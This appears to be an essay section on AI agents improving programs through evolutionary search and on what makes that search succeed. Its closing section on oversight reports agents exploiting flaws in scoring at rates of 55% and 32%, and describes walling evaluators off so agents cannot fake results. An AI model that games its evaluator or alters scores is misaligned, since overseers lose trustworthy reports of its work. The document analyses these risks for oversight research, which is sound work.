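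However, the loop is poor evidence for success without foresight. VAL simulates the moves on a model of the blocks before anyone touches a real one, so the checker gives the combined system lookahead. The argument from inability to plan therefore still has some force for goals that have no adequate checker.

Its premise, that language models can't plan, is now much harder to defend as a flat claim. The Blocks World figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and reasoning models have since written long, original proofs. The point about checkers holds whether or not language models can plan.

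### What the successful searches had in common

Kambhampati and colleagues also offer an explanation for reports of models planning well. Often the parts of the task didn't interfere with each other, or the world was "forgiving and ergodic", meaning roughly that mistakes did little harm and the agent could always get back to where it had been. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve worked in an extremely forgiving world. Their successes met five conditions:

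- A trial was cheap compared with the budget.
- A failed trial did no lasting harm.
- The score came back at once and was correct.
- Partial success raised the score.
- The search could always return to an earlier candidate and start again from there.

The first condition alone rules out many problems. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long various results take to check. Checking AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres takes about 0.6 seconds. Testing a fast-charging method on a physical battery takes about four days, even if the researchers stop after 100 charging cycles. A thousand trials, run one after another, would take about ten minutes for the spheres and 11 years for the battery.

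The table applies the conditions to four kinds of goal.

| Condition | Speeding up a kernel | Improving a training method | Running a business | A goal with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trial | yes, often seconds | yes, on small models | rarely | no |
| Harmless failure | yes | yes, apart from computing time | no | no |
| Quick, correct score | yes, if the tests are strict | mostly | no, slow and noisy | comes too late to use |
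| Credit for partial success | yes | yes | sometimes | comes too late to use |
| Way back to the start | yes | yes | no | no |

Suppose a shop raises its prices for a month to see what happens. The month's profit also depends on the weather and on what competitors do, so it is a poor score for the decision. If the change was a mistake, the shop can restore the old prices, but some customers won't return.

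Parts of a business do meet the conditions. One task in *Janus* is to manage perishable stock in a simulation, and a retailer can test a forecasting program on past sales. Evolutionary search could improve many such parts even if no one had an evaluator for the whole business. An agent could also run a business by correcting its mistakes as they appear, but the business would have to survive them.

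Laboratory work falls between writing kernels and running businesses. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) compares agents that speed up scientific software with SynAgent, a system that makes materials in a physical laboratory. Both form and test hypotheses, but a software agent can undo a bad edit instantly, while a failed synthesis uses up its ingredients.

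If a goal allows only one attempt, all the trials have to take place in a model or a rehearsal. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of planning tasks for Mars rovers, where people and programs check different aspects of a proposed plan before a rover carries it out.

### Computer systems research

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that research on the performance of computer systems suits this kind of search particularly well. Researchers can easily measure whether a new scheduler is faster and whether it still completes every job. The code they want to improve is often short, and they already have simulators in which to test it. The team tried the approach on 11 problems, mainly using OpenEvolve. No search took more than 12 hours or cost more than $20, although people also spent between a few hours and a few days preparing each one.

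One problem was how to use spot instances, which are spare cloud computers that rent for 60% to 90% less than usual but can disappear at any moment. Each interruption delays the job, which still has to meet its deadline. When a job is behind schedule, the best published rule takes any available spot instance, even one that will disappear before doing much work. After 389 rounds, OpenEvolve produced a rule that tracks how stable the supply has been recently and sometimes waits for a better instance. This rule saved 7% more on average than the published one.

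A version with several cloud regions shows how the search can learn from failures that harm no one. Between rounds 5 and 12, it tried rules that cut costs so aggressively that jobs missed their deadlines. Customers would have received their results late in a real cloud, but in the simulator the failures only steered later rounds towards more balanced rules. By round 63, the search had found a rule that cost 26% less than a hand-tuned baseline.

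Another problem was how to spread a language model's "experts" across chips. The search found a zigzag pattern that at first didn't help and sometimes made the balance worse. The pattern helped only when later programs used it at several stages of the calculation. The final program took 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for an unpublished program from a leading AI lab.

Other cases went less well. OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published method for scheduling database transactions as they arrive, and the model had probably seen that method in training. The longest of the 11 searches, for ways to compress a language model, took 12 hours and ended with a method that was 14.2% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

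The follow-up study, *Let the Barbarians In*, repeated each search three times, with 100 rounds per run. On the single-region spot-instance problem, OpenEvolve's rules now cost more on average than the published rule (112.7 and 107.4 with two models, against 101.7), while GEPA's rules cost less (99.1 and 95.7). So even where the conditions hold, success can depend on the system and the length of the run.

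Cheng and colleagues expect the approach to do badly where a change affects many interacting parts, as in the protocols that separate computers use to agree on a shared record. They also exclude problems where nobody can reliably check that a new version does the same job as the old one. A simulator may also leave out something important. The one for balancing experts was only 168 lines long, so its results are predictions about how programs will perform on real chips. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres, however, moved successfully from a simulator to the live system.

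### AI research on AI

AI research meets most of the conditions too, at least on a small scale. In early 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent spend two days experimenting with how a small language model is trained. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

Ning, Li and colleagues studied the process in more detail in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026). Their agents read a shared record of earlier trials, proposed a change to the training code, ran the changed code and added the result to the record. People did not choose trials or repair failures after the launch.

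| Task | Start | End | Trials | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model under a size limit (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| Language model with fixed training time (benchmark score, higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| Image classifier with at least 96% accuracy (seconds to train, lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

The gains were 0.8%, 38.7% and 4.6%. Only 45 of the 1,197 trials produced an improvement worth keeping, and hundreds crashed or broke a rule. That success rate is good enough when a failure uses a few minutes on some chips, but a company that made its business decisions this way would soon fail.

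Accumulating results in a shared record seems to have helped. On the first task, agents with the record improved the score by 0.73% in 200 trials, while agents without it improved it by 0.33%, though each figure comes from a single run. Failures were also useful. If a fast image classifier just missed the accuracy limit, the record included its time and accuracy, so a later agent could start from it.

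In the second task, one agent noticed that a slow piece of code was holding up training and replaced it. Later agents saw from the record that this had freed up time, and they used it to train on more text, which raised the score. No one had to plan both steps at the start. However, the first agent diagnosed a problem before acting, so its proposal was far from blind. These results support P4 for AI research, but they don't show that systems could do that research without foresight.

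They also have a limited range. Ning and colleagues say that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In another project, *AutoScientists* (2026), seven of 75 experiments improved a small language model, and more than half of the total gain came from halving the batch size. Ning and colleagues name "affordable iteration" as a condition for the approach, and the largest training runs clearly do not meet it. Small models are useful to researchers partly because they can stand in for large ones while using less compute.

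### Replacing expensive trials with predictions

Liu and colleagues' system, Janus, deliberately makes stand-ins for the real test. It evolves a population of candidate programs alongside a population of *proxy evaluators*, short programs that estimate how well a candidate would do in that test. A language model writes both and can build knowledge of the subject into a proxy, such as the fact that a network suddenly starts to lose data once traffic exceeds its capacity. Janus then adjusts the proxy's numbers to fit the real results so far.

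The proxies decide which candidates get a real test. In slightly simplified notation, each candidate's priority is

α = *w*₁*ps* + *w*₂*pσ* + *w*₃*η*,

where *p* is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, *s* its predicted quality, *σ* the uncertainty of that prediction and *η* how different the candidate is from earlier ones. The *w*s are weights. The second term sends some candidates to the real test because the proxies are unsure about them, and the results help to correct the proxies.

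Liu and colleagues counted how many real tests Janus needed to get 99% of the improvement that a similar search without proxies had achieved.

| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network traffic | 222 | 100 |
| Designing a device that separates colours of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Stocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

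The average saving was 59.1%. But the "real" tests were also simulations, so Janus has not yet been shown to produce the same saving with physical batteries or actual shops.

A proxy can also mislead the search. In an example with fluorescent proteins, Liu and colleagues trained a proxy once and used it to guide a search. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9, because the search had moved to proteins unlike those the proxy was trained on. On four of the five tasks, searching with a more conventional proxy did worse than searching without one. Janus guards against this by letting only real results into the archive of candidate programs.

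A proxy evaluator provides foresight. In Janus, it predicts only one step ahead, because every new candidate descends from a parent that has passed a real test. A system that built several generations on predictions alone would be looking further ahead. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun uses the term "world model" for a predictor that makes this possible, and says scientists could use one to run virtual experiments before real ones.

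AI research agents have begun to make such predictions themselves. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports that models tested a new training method on artificial data before starting a full training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model for AI research on predicted experimental results, because real experiments are too expensive to run in large numbers. These predictions then shape how the model approaches its next problem.

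So P4 fails for many goals outside computing, and people usually make up for expensive trials by adding foresight. To that extent, those who find weak planning reassuring are right. But the foresight doesn't have to come from the language model. A model that plans badly becomes much more capable when connected to a good simulator, so testing the model alone can underestimate what the whole system will achieve.

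### Oversight when there is no plan to read

If an agent has made a plan, an overseer can read it and object before the agent acts. An evolutionary search may have no plan to read. Someone who read every proposal in round 5 of the cloud-scheduling search could have learned what each edit was for, but not what rule the search would reach in round 63. The best advance evidence of where a search will end up is its evaluator, because the evaluator determines which candidates survive. An overseer can study it before the run and look for unwanted programs that would score well.

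This makes it important to keep the evaluator out of the agents' reach. Ning and colleagues measured all scores outside the code the agents could edit, so a program couldn't simply print a better result. *Athanor* (2026), which describes agents that run long series of training experiments, hides the final test questions from them.

Hidden evaluations may also affect how honestly a system works. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite its own code and kept the versions that did best on hidden evaluations. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents exploited flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. A hand-designed agent had a rate of 39%. The fall is encouraging, but 32% is still a lot of cheating, and the result doesn't establish that the hidden evaluations caused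 the change.

In one respect, a search like this is easier to oversee than a planner, because it tests and records every step. Ning and colleagues' log records the hypothesis, the edit, the score and any failure for each trial, and an auditor can use it without access to the model's internals. If the final program does something strange, the auditor can find the edit that introduced the behavior and rerun the program without it. A planner's written reasons are harder to check, since they may not be what produced its decisions.

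The log is only as informative as the measurements in it. If the evaluator doesn't count dropped transactions, a scheduler that drops most of them is logged as a success. Much of the log's value also depends on being able to repeat a trial. An agent that emails customers can keep an equally complete record, but nobody can rerun the week without one of the emails to see what effect it had.
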